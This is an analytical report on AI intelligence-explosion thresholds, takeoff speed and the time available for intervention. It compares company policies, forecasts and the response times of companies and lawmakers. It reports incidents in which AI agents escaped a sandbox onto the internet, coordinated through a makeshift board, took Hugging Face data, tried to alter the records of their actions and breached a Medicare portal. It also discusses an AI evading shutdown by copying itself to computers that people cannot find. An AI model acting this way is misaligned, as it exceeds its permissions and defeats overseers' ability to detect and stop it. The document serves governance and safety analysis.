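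Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. The 2025 versions set the threshold at a year in which effective compute grew, or looked likely to grow, as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to progress substantially faster than between 2020 and 2024, such as twice as fast.

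Companies revise these documents often, and the numbers belong to the 2025 versions. The table compares them with the other definitions.

| Definition | What speeds up | Earlier pace | Multiple | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of advances in months or less | AI | Last few years | About 2 to 30 or more | Long enough to make years of progress |
| Multiple years in one, through software | AI | Not stated | At least 2 | A year |
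| Six years in two | AI | 2018 to 2024 | 3 | Two years |
| An order of magnitude faster | Technology | Not stated | More than 10 | Not stated |
| World output doubles in a year | The economy | A doubling every 15 years | 15 | A year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI | 2024 | 5 | Several months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective training compute | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | A year |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI | 2020 to 2024 | 2, as an example | Not stated |

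OpenAI's number is a multiple of the pace of progress in 2024, while Anthropic's is a multiple of the average pace since 2018, so the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's fivefold figure looks much less cautious than Anthropic's, but the gap is narrower than it looks if progress in 2024 was slower than that average, and wider if it was faster.

### Faster than when, and with whose chips

The choice of baseline already matters. METR's time horizon originally doubled about every seven months, but Chan and colleagues report that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. Progress on this scale is now 2.3 times as fast as it was before 2024, which is more than the multiple in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, but it hasn't sped up compared with the past two years.

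Researchers already had the same impression in the 2023 survey, where 60 percent said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working on it and 17 percent said the first half.

If the baseline is always the previous year, progress can accelerate for years without reaching any threshold in the table. For example, if the pace rises by half each year, every annual comparison gives a multiple of 1.5, which is below all the thresholds, even though progress after four years is about five times as fast as at the start.

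The comparison also depends on how much past progress came from new chips. Suppose a company's stock of chips and its algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year, so the two combined have grown ninefold a year. Ho and Whitfill's definition requires multiple years of AI progress through software alone. To match two years of that combined growth in one year without new chips, efficiency would have to grow 81-fold, as much as it usually grows in four years.

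The company that handed its research to AI on January 1 raised its efficiency 27-fold in a year, compared with threefold a year before, so it made three years of software progress in one. But if its chips had also tripled annually until then, the combined gain had been ninefold a year, and 27-fold is only a year and a half of AI progress. The woman who saw an explosion in the records might then have to withdraw her verdict. However, new chips would have counted toward Anthropic's 2025 threshold, because effective training compute rises with the number of chips as well as with better software.

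Chan and colleagues would reject the same company for another reason. They think a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but this company's pace jumped once in January and then stayed constant.

### Three times as fast for four months

Suppose AI progress runs at three times its earlier pace from March through June and then returns to normal. Those four months bring twelve months of progress at the earlier pace. The whole calendar year brings twenty months of progress, twelve from the burst and eight from the rest of the year.

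This falls short of Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires *years* of advances. Fitting even two years of advances into four months would take a sixfold pace. It falls only slightly short of Ho and Whitfill's definition, since two more months at the threefold pace would have brought the year's total to 24 months.

The question for METR's forecasters was about progress at more than three times the usual pace, so the burst is on the boundary if pace alone counts. If the question means six years of progress in two, the burst falls well short, because the two years around it contain only 32 months of progress. The burst is also below OpenAI's fivefold threshold and the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts survey, and four months of faster AI research wouldn't double world output. It does exceed Google DeepMind's twofold example, which has no minimum duration.

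Whether Anthropic's 2025 threshold counts as crossed depends on the date of the assessment. Looking back in December, the company would see 20 months of progress in the year and conclude that nobody had crossed it. But the threshold also covered growth that looked likely. In April, an analyst who expected the new pace to continue would have projected three years of progress over the next twelve months, well above the threshold.

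Both answers are reasonable on that date. Requiring a long minimum duration avoids counting short bursts as explosions, but it also means nobody can confirm a real explosion until that period is over. Without this requirement, the definition can be applied immediately, but it would sometimes count a month in which progress was fast by chance.

### From twice to ten times the pace

How much that delay matters depends on how quickly the pace is rising. In the scenario Chan and colleagues calculate for full automation, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about 17 months, and what originally took a year then takes about five weeks.

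The equation behind the scenario also gives the dates on which progress passes the lower thresholds.

| Pace, as a multiple of the original | Months after full automation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 17.1 |

The pace takes more than nine months to double, but less than two months to go from fivefold to tenfold. Over the first twelve months, the company makes about 17 months of progress, which no definition in the earlier table would clearly count as an explosion. An official who waited for two years of progress within a twelve-month period would be waiting until the sixteenth month, when the pace would already be above fivefold.

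To see six years of progress within two, the official would have to wait until the nineteenth month, when progress, according to the equation, is running at about 50 times its original pace. The equation probably no longer describes anything real by then, because Chan and colleagues leave out shortages of computing power and data for simplicity.

The five-week figure also depends on what a year's worth of progress includes. The calculation starts from software gains alone, at about 6.3-fold a year. More chips have also improved AI in recent years. If they added another 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's stock grows, then software progress at ten times its earlier pace, on a fixed supply of chips, would be only about six times as fast as the earlier combined progress. A year of progress would then take between eight and nine weeks. That is still extremely fast, but the lower multiple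 is the right one to compare with a threshold for AI progress as a whole.

### How big and how quick

Chan and colleagues follow one path based on central estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) instead runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (Monte Carlo simulation).

Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI can do all of a company's research. For each human researcher, the company could run 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is equivalent to 900 researchers. A company with 2,000 researchers would therefore have the equivalent of 1.8 million.

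Today's chips could probably support that many. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On tests of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens for runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. These figures assume that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current models.

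The size and speed of the explosion depend on how fast progress is just after AI takes over research, the returns to that research, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits.

The starting pace is hard to estimate because 900 times as many researchers wouldn't make progress 900 times as fast. If λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, is 0.6, progress becomes about 59 times as fast. But if labour accounts for only a third of research effort and computing for experiments accounts for the rest, the same AI workforce on the same chips makes progress only about four times as fast.

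A simplified example shows how the other two inputs work. Software efficiency used to double every 4.5 months, and AI initially makes it double five times as fast, so the first doubling takes about four weeks. The table compares what happens if each later doubling takes 24 percent less time than the one before, the same time, or 31 percent more.

| | Shorter doublings | Equal doublings | Longer doublings |
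|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 10 doublings (3.75 years at the old pace) | 3.5 months | 9 months | 40 months |
| Time for 40 doublings (15 years at the old pace) | 3.8 months | 3 years | 12,000 years |
| Progress in the first year, if 40 doublings are possible | 15 years | 5 years | 2.3 years |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the limits of software determine how big the explosion is but have almost no effect on how long it takes, since thirty extra doublings add about a week. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the limits hardly matter, because progress slows long before it reaches them.

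In the column with longer doublings, *r* is below 1, so progress slows from the start, but the first year still contains more than two years of software progress. Progress that starts fast enough can therefore meet a definition by compressed time even as it slows. Economists who define an explosion by self-sustaining acceleration would not count this as one.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. Their baseline is the recent pace of progress from chips and software together, which is demanding because the explosion itself uses only software. Any new chips that arrived during the explosion would add to the progress.

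The limits of software are the weakest input. To estimate them, one of the authors interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the results. In reply to a reader, he called the estimates especially speculative. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. The 20 percent figure is therefore probably too low if the other inputs are right. The 60 percent figure depends more on the starting pace and the returns to research.

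### The pace in 2026

In October 2026, Google reported finding no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is the most direct statement by a company about its own pace. If the finding is right, Google is below even the twofold acceleration it gave as an example in its 2025 framework. The finding seems to conflict with Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

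The two can both be true, even apart from the different meanings of the term. As easy discoveries run out, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up its pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a laboratory whose efficiency doubles every 4.5 months must multiply its effort by about 3.4 each year, which is more than frontier companies have added through hiring. AI could have made up the difference. If so, it would be a major reason progress hasn't slowed, even though the overall pace would look the same as before.

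Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of their research in September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, but that share can't be used to calculate how many times faster the research is than before.

AI might do a rising share of AI research without making it faster, and OpenAI's tests of its own models suggest one reason. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Such tasks can hold up a project even when AI does nearly everything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers often need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

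METR's time horizons are the best public evidence that AI progress has sped up, but the speedup is hard to attribute to AI itself. Companies were also buying chips, hiring staff and expanding reinforcement learning after 2024, and any of these could have shortened the time horizons' doubling time from seven months to three.

Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI laboratories among the biggest unknowns. They ask companies to publish what share of technical advances AI produces and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI for research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, because companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

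Quarterly efficiency reports would be enough to apply most of the definitions that concern AI progress, if they always used the same year for comparison and listed the contribution of new chips separately. But in Chan and colleagues' scenario, the pace rises from fivefold to tenfold in less than two months, so quarterly reports could miss that whole increase.

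## How fast is too fast to intervene

People can intervene if the warning time is longer than the response time, so no single speed of AI progress rules out intervention. The warning time runs from the first usable sign of danger to the point after which intervention no longer works. The response time is how long people take to detect the problem, decide what to do, carry it out and check that it worked. Missing a two-month surge does little harm if a government can act within a week and still has a year to do it. Even daily reports won't help a government that needs two years and has only one.

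*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026), a paper on governing self-improving AI, makes a similar point with interest rates. Money that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, while money that grows by 7 percent a minute doubles in about ten minutes. The curve has the same shape in both cases, so whether the growth is gentle depends on how quickly somebody has to respond to it.

### Bostrom's three takeoffs

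The best-known classification of takeoffs uses calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult with access to modern information and technology. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to try different approaches one after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties and build new infrastructure. Bostrom expects that better solutions would make most earlier preparations obsolete.

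A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond, but they can't test several approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. They can apply the institutions and security systems they already have, but have no time to develop new ones. A small group might keep the project secret, although a government watching for such projects could nationalise it or shut it down. Bostrom thinks the upheaval could hinder a well-organised response, or make people accept more radical measures than they would in calmer times.

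A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and it could be over before anyone notices anything unusual. The outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand. If the takeoff lasts days, people might still manage a simple action, such as opening the "nuclear suitcase", the briefcase a president uses to order a nuclear strike.

These classes are a useful first guide, but the length of a takeoff isn't the same as the warning time. In a two-year takeoff, people who recognise the danger after 18 months have at most six months left, and less if intervention stops working before the machine reaches strong superintelligence. They could also recognise the danger years before the takeoff starts. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an online essay, likewise argues that real-world time often, but not always, correlates with people's ability to influence the outcome.

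### The argument from speed

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the general case for worrying about speed in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may cause very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
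2. Faster change gives people less control over what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Change could become so fast that people have almost no part in it.
4. If people don't keep taking part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The second premise is about ordinary safety habits, all of which take time. People notice problems while they are still small, correct course, prepare for what they can foresee, and try to understand a situation before responding to it.

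AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. The stopping distance is how far the car travels while the driver reacts plus how far it travels while braking. At 72 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before touching the brake, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a collision with something 25 metres ahead. The same speed is safe on a clear road where the driver can see 200 metres ahead.

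The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Grace, Young and Hart list the objection that deliberate steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive. They also concede that the argument seems to apply to many technologies and may not identify the dangerous ones. But someone who rejects the fourth premise can still accept the second and third, which are enough to show that people could lose the ability to intervene.

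### Comparing warning time with response time

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *n* be the number of times capability doubles between the first usable alarm and the point of no return. *D* is the time each doubling takes, and *R* is the response time. The warning time is *nD*, so people can intervene in time only if:

nD > R, or equivalently D > R/n

An alarm is usable if it convinces somebody with the power to act. The time available to intervene starts then, even if nobody in charge believed an earlier worrying test result.

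With *n* = 5, capability rises 32-fold between the alarm and the point of no return. A response that takes 15 days is fast enough if each doubling takes more than 3 days. A new law that takes two years is fast enough only if each doubling takes more than 4.8 months. If capability doubles every month, there are five months to respond, which is enough for the 15-day response but not for the law.

Pesce argues that governance lasts exactly as long as the people in charge can respond faster than the system changes. If "change" means a doubling, this condition is stricter than necessary, because people with five doublings' notice can take nearly five doubling times to respond and still succeed.

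Acceleration makes the condition harder to meet. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, five doublings take about 1.94 times as long as the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16). To meet the condition, the first doubling has to last over half as long as the response. The table gives the minimum length of a doubling for three response times.

| Response time | Five equal doublings | Two equal doublings | Five doublings, each half as long as the last (length of the first) |
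|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3 days | 7.5 days | 7.7 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 46 days |
| 2 years | 4.8 months | 12 months | 12.4 months |

When each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a later point of no return adds little warning time, because all the doublings after the first one that follows the alarm take no longer in total than that first one. Sounding the alarm one doubling earlier helps far more. That earlier doubling takes twice as long as the one after it, so including it would roughly double the warning time.

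The acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate is milder, since each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. The first five doublings take 14 months, and all later doublings combined would take only about five more months. If lawmakers need two years to pass a law and start on the day AI takes over the research, they will finish too late wherever the point of no return lies, unless rounds have a minimum length that stops the doublings from getting shorter.

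### Late alarms, infrequent tests and an unknown deadline

The first convincing sign of danger might be an accident, and it might come late. In a 2021 passage that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses "warning shots", smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and governments will have little time to act on what they learn.

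If the alarm comes three doublings late, only two of the five remain. The 15-day response then works only if each doubling takes more than 7.5 days, and the two-year law works only if each takes more than a year. A late alarm does even more harm when progress is accelerating. Suppose the first doubling takes ten days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All five take 19.4 days, which is enough for a 15-day response. If nobody recognises the danger until the first doubling is over, 9.4 days remain, which is too few for the same response.

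A company can also miss a sign because it isn't testing at the time. Suppose it tests its models every 90 days, capability doubles every ten days, and five doublings separate the first detectable sign from the point of no return. The company then has 50 days, and a 15-day response can succeed only if a test takes place within the first 35. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, this happens in 39 percent of cases.

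To be sure of success, planners have to add the longest possible wait for a test to the response time. The 15-day response then takes up to 105 days, so it is sure to work only if each doubling takes more than 21 days, rather than more than 3. For the two-year law, the minimum doubling time rises only from 4.8 to 5.4 months. More frequent testing therefore helps emergency measures far more than legislation.

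The hardest number to find is *n*, the number of doublings before the point of no return, because nobody knows where that point lies. Suppose capability doubles every four days and *n* is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. A 15-day response would be too slow if *n* is 1, 2 or 3, which is a third of the cases, even though the average *n* of 5 allows 20 days. For a 15-day response to work even when *n* is 1, doublings would have to take more than 15 days.

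Doublings of algorithmic efficiency are also an imperfect guide to danger. A model could gain no dangerous new abilities over several doublings, then gain two in the next. The formula works best with a measure that closely follows the danger in question, such as how well a model can break into computer systems.

AI might also shorten response times. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI will help people detect and respond to risks as well as create them faster. If AI sped up progress and every step of a response tenfold, people would be no worse off. But some steps are hard to speed up. Suppose capability doubles every six months, so that five doublings give 30 months' warning. Suppose also that passing a law takes 24 months, with 18 for analysis and drafting and 6 for hearings and votes. If AI speeds up progress, analysis and drafting tenfold but can't shorten the hearings and votes,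 the warning time falls to 3 months while the response time falls only to 7.8 months.

### Stopping, steering and deciding in advance

Stopping a process requires making one decision and carrying it out. Steering it takes longer, because people have to make a correction, see what it does and then make another. If steering takes *k* successive corrections and each takes time *R*, the condition becomes *nD* > *kR*. With five doublings' notice and 15 days per correction, there is time for three corrections only if each doubling takes more than 9 days, compared with 3 days for a single intervention. This is why Bostrom expects people to be able to try one approach after another only in a slow takeoff.

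Stopping can also give people time to steer. If a pause halts progress, people only have to put it in place within the warning time. For example, if capability doubles every four days and people have five doublings' notice, they have 20 days, which is enough for a halt that takes 15 days to impose. Lawmakers could then spend two years writing permanent rules, provided that the pause held and nobody else continued the work.

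Deciding in advance shortens the response. Suppose a company takes 15 days to respond to an alarm: two to confirm it, ten to decide what to do, one to shut down the training run and two to check that the run has stopped. If the company has already agreed to stop at a certain test result, it can skip the ten days of deliberation. The response then takes five days and works as long as doublings take more than one day. In a takeoff of hours or less, Bostrom thinks people could respond only in ways they had decided on in advance.

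Ord's list of possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement includes limits on how much capability can grow in a month and enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels. A monthly limit directly affects *D*. If capability can grow by at most 15 percent a month, a doubling takes just under five months and five doublings take almost 25, slightly longer than the two-year law. An enforced pause adds its own length to the warning time.

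But people who make rules in advance have to guess what the danger will look like. If they set the threshold low, a faulty test could shut down harmless work, and the company might start ignoring the rule. If they set it high to avoid false alarms, the alarm comes later, when fewer doublings remain. Someone deciding at the time can consider facts nobody foresaw, but only if there is time to think.

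### Why nuclear reactors are controllable

Engineers already control nuclear chain reactions, which would otherwise be much too fast for people to manage. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains why writers on AI often compare it to a nuclear pile. As people add nuclear fuel to a pile, little happens until it reaches a critical mass. The chain reaction then runs much faster than the human actions that assembled the pile. A collection of AI systems might similarly improve very little by itself until it reached a critical level of intelligence.

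Power reactors depend on the same late neutrons that kept Fermi's reactor slow enough to control. Most neutrons appear the moment an atom splits, but a few come from the later decay of the fragments. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which a generation takes about 0.00005 seconds for the immediate neutrons and an average of 12.5 seconds for the late ones. Only 0.65 percent of the neutrons are late, but they raise the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as it would be without them.

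In *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, an online physics reference, Nave calculates how a similar delay affects doubling time. In his example, each generation has 0.1 percent more neutrons than the last, so doubling takes 693 generations. If a generation takes a thousandth of a second, the reaction doubles in 0.69 seconds. If 0.65 percent of the neutrons are delayed by an average of 14 seconds, it doubles in 63.8 seconds. That gives machinery time to insert control rods, which absorb neutrons.

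Nave adds that during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, safety devices shut down the reactor within nine seconds of the triggering event. In his example, the reaction would grow by about 10 percent in nine seconds with the delayed neutrons, and about 8,000-fold without them. Safety devices that take nine seconds would therefore be useful only with the delayed neutrons. The accident also shows that stopping a process may not end the danger. Part of the Three Mile Island core melted after the chain reaction had stopped, because the fuel continued to give off heat.

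The late neutrons slow the reaction only until the instant neutrons can sustain it by themselves, a state called prompt criticality. This happens at a multiplication factor only slightly above 1. Fermi's factor of 1.0006 was less than a tenth of the way from 1 to that point.

Pesce compares delayed neutrons to the months needed to train a model, the years needed to build chip factories and power stations, and the points where a person must approve the next step. He argues that these delays currently keep the cycle slow enough for institutions to respond.

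The comparison fails in some important ways because companies can remove many of the delays in AI development, while no operator can make the late neutrons arrive sooner. Pesce points out that researchers are building systems that improve while in use, without waiting for the next training run. Competition also gives companies a reason to drop human approvals, because each one takes time.

Fermi also knew where the threshold was. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how he announced in advance which withdrawal of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. His precautions were poor by modern standards, since the reactor was under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago and had no containment building. The essay argues that he avoided disaster because he understood the reaction,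 and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. AI developers don't know the value of *n* in the formula, so they can't calculate how far they are from losing control, as Fermi could.

His instruments also measured the reaction directly and continuously, whereas AI companies test their models at intervals, with benchmarks that capture only part of what the models can do. In a well-designed reactor, rising temperature slows the reaction even if nobody acts. AI's closest equivalent is that ideas get harder to find as research advances, but researchers disagree about whether that would be enough to prevent acceleration.

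### Whether it could happen in days

Bostrom suggested in a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, that an AI that repeatedly improves itself might reach radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". Many people doubt that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in hours or days. In his 2014 book of the same title, Bostrom explains why he thinks a takeoff would probably be explosive. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", how strongly the system resists improvement. He expects effort to rise as AI attracts more investment, and to rise faster after a "crossover", when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. He also thinks recalcitrance may be low around human level.

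*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, questions whether the crossover would come soon. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, this saves 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to help with most of a company's work before improving it creates a strong feedback loop. Frontier AI companies are much closer to that point than Google was with its search engine, because their models now do a large share of the research and engineering.

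*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly against a fast takeoff and accuses Bostrom of circular reasoning. For example, Bostrom suggests that an AI could improve suddenly by reading huge amounts of text, but reading quickly doesn't help if nobody has yet worked out how to build the next, better version. Researchers also need time for trial and error to make the parts of a complex system work together, and some algorithms can't run much faster on more chips.

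The author also argues that even a superintelligent AI would need years to gain decisive power over the world. It would have to test new technologies on real materials, build factories and obtain energy, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up most of that. One reader replied that an AI could order custom proteins by mail and use them to build machines that copy themselves, starting from a tiny amount of material. The author answered that an operation large enough to challenge governments would still need laboratories, equipment and permits.

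By contrast, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds no meaningful minimum for how long AI would take to become superhuman, and concludes that AI could plausibly become a major or dominant actor within days or weeks. But the lack of a proven minimum only shows that such speeds can't be ruled out.

The 2018 objection is strong against a takeoff in hours that depends on training new models, since one training run now takes months. It is weaker as a general account of research speed, because it assumes that researchers would have only human-level thinking to work with until machines matched people, and companies can already run enormous numbers of AI agents at once. The objection about factories doesn't show that people would have years to intervene. They could lose the ability to stop an AI long before it built any factories, for instance if it had copied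 itself to computers they couldn't find.

Progress could also be much slower than that and still be too fast for institutions to keep up. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research a constant ten times faster. If *A(t)* is the level of capability that human researchers would have reached after time *t*, the actual level is *A(10t)*, so each year brings a decade of progress. The curve keeps the same shape, so if progress was exponential before, it still is, and capability doesn't become infinite in finite time.

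Suppose capability would have doubled once a year without the speed-up, and the point of no return is five doublings away. With the speed-up, capability doubles about every five weeks, so those five doublings take six months instead of five years. A law that takes two years to pass would have passed three years before the point of no return, but now passes 18 months after it. An emergency measure that takes 15 days to pass would still be in place months before that point.

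Ord argues that such a speed-up could be dangerous for several reasons. AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, deliberation within companies or society's understanding of what was happening. If a company released a new model every six months, each release would contain five years of progress at the old pace, and people couldn't learn from the harm that intermediate models might have caused. A rival three months behind the leader would be as far behind as one that trailed by two and a half years at the old pace, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

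Faster progress could also force governments to make more decisions at once. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. It argues that people can't always leave these decisions to future AI systems. Sandberg (2018) warns of gaps between a system's speed and that of its oversight, and of a "change budget", which so much change could use up. In Ord's case, a parliament that needed two years to pass a law would face twenty years' worth of new questions in that time.

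## How long real interventions take, and what besides speed can prevent them

The earlier examples of a 15-day emergency measure and a two-year law used round numbers. Real response times range from 35 seconds, for stopping a model's output, to 13 years, for governments to agree to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. These times are hard to compare because they cover different parts of a response. The 35 seconds, for instance, don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

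### Inside a company

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent being trained at OpenAI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, used a gap in the network filtering to reach the public internet and send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

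Detection therefore took about 15 of the 162 minutes. The rest was spent deciding what to do and doing it, and the timeline doesn't show how long each took.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set targets for such cases. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Assuming the September alert belonged in this class, the company detected the problem well within its target but stopped the run two hours late.

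OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research infrastructure. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. With this system and the 30-minute rule, the September response would have taken at most 43 minutes from the first query. Nearly all of that time would have been spent waiting for the alert and having people check it, so a faster halt would hardly help.

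OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On October 23 it said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has said it will not resume training the model that got online.

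KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. The earlier one followed a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. If agents succeed in altering such records, detection could take far longer than 12 minutes. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

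### Telling a government

New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California's SB 53 already requires reports within 15 days (both figures are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report an incident, but not how long it takes to notice one.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer, although those are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about. The company announced these targets on September 16 along with six incidents. The oldest, in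 which a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service without asking the user, dated from the previous October and took 11 months to become public.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between detecting the breach and reporting it, and the two dates alone don't show how long that was.

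Fast reports are also of limited use if they omit important information. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which measurements companies must report.

### Laws and treaties

California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, about 12 months after its introduction. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Both bills took about nine months to be signed, so most of the difference comes from the delay between signature and effect, which was three months in California and a year in New York.

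These figures leave out failed attempts. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years to bring a frontier AI law into force.

International rules take much longer. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

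### If a year's progress took five weeks

In Chan and colleagues' scenario, AI progress eventually speeds up until a year's worth at the original pace takes five weeks, so each day brings more than ten days' worth. The table shows how long the progress made during each response would have taken at the original pace.

| Response | What the time covers | Time taken | Equivalent at the original pace |
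|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's central halt | Execution | 35 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Stopping the agent on September 20 | Detection, decision and execution | 2.7 hours | A little over a day |
| Report under the RAISE Act | Reporting | 72 hours | 1 month |
| Report under SB 53 | Reporting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Australia learns of the Medicare breach | Detection and reporting | About 3 months | 2.6 years |
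| SB 53, from bill to force | Decision and execution | 12 months | 10 years |
| RAISE Act, from bill to force | Decision and execution | 22 months | 19 years |
| Agreement to develop rules on autonomous weapons | Part of the decision | 13 years | 136 years |

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how much warning people get. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every 13 days, five doublings' notice would give people about nine weeks. The halt and the manual shutdown would both easily fit within that time. A report under either law would too, and would leave the government at least seven weeks to act on it. News of a breach that took as long as in the Australian case would arrive after the nine weeks had passed, and a bill that moved as quickly as SB 53 would take effect almost ten months too late.

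With only two doublings' notice, people would have 26 days. A report under SB 53 could use up 15 of them, leaving 11 for the government to decide on a response and carry it out. A report under the RAISE Act would leave 23.

At this pace, nobody could pass either act in response to an alarm. If an act is already in force, only its reporting deadline uses up warning time.

### Why people might not act even with enough time

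OpenAI's 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. The halt is useless if nobody sees a reason to order it, or if those who do lack the authority to order it. Problems like these, rather than the speed of AI, are arguably the main obstacle to intervention.

Politicians in the United States disagree about who should have that authority. Stan describes two rival bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the companies, and another senator blocked it in September. That month, Newsom ordered California officials to advance a shutdown mechanism of their own. Even a clear order might be hard to carry out, because large models run in data centres around the world, and the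 developer may not control all of those centres.

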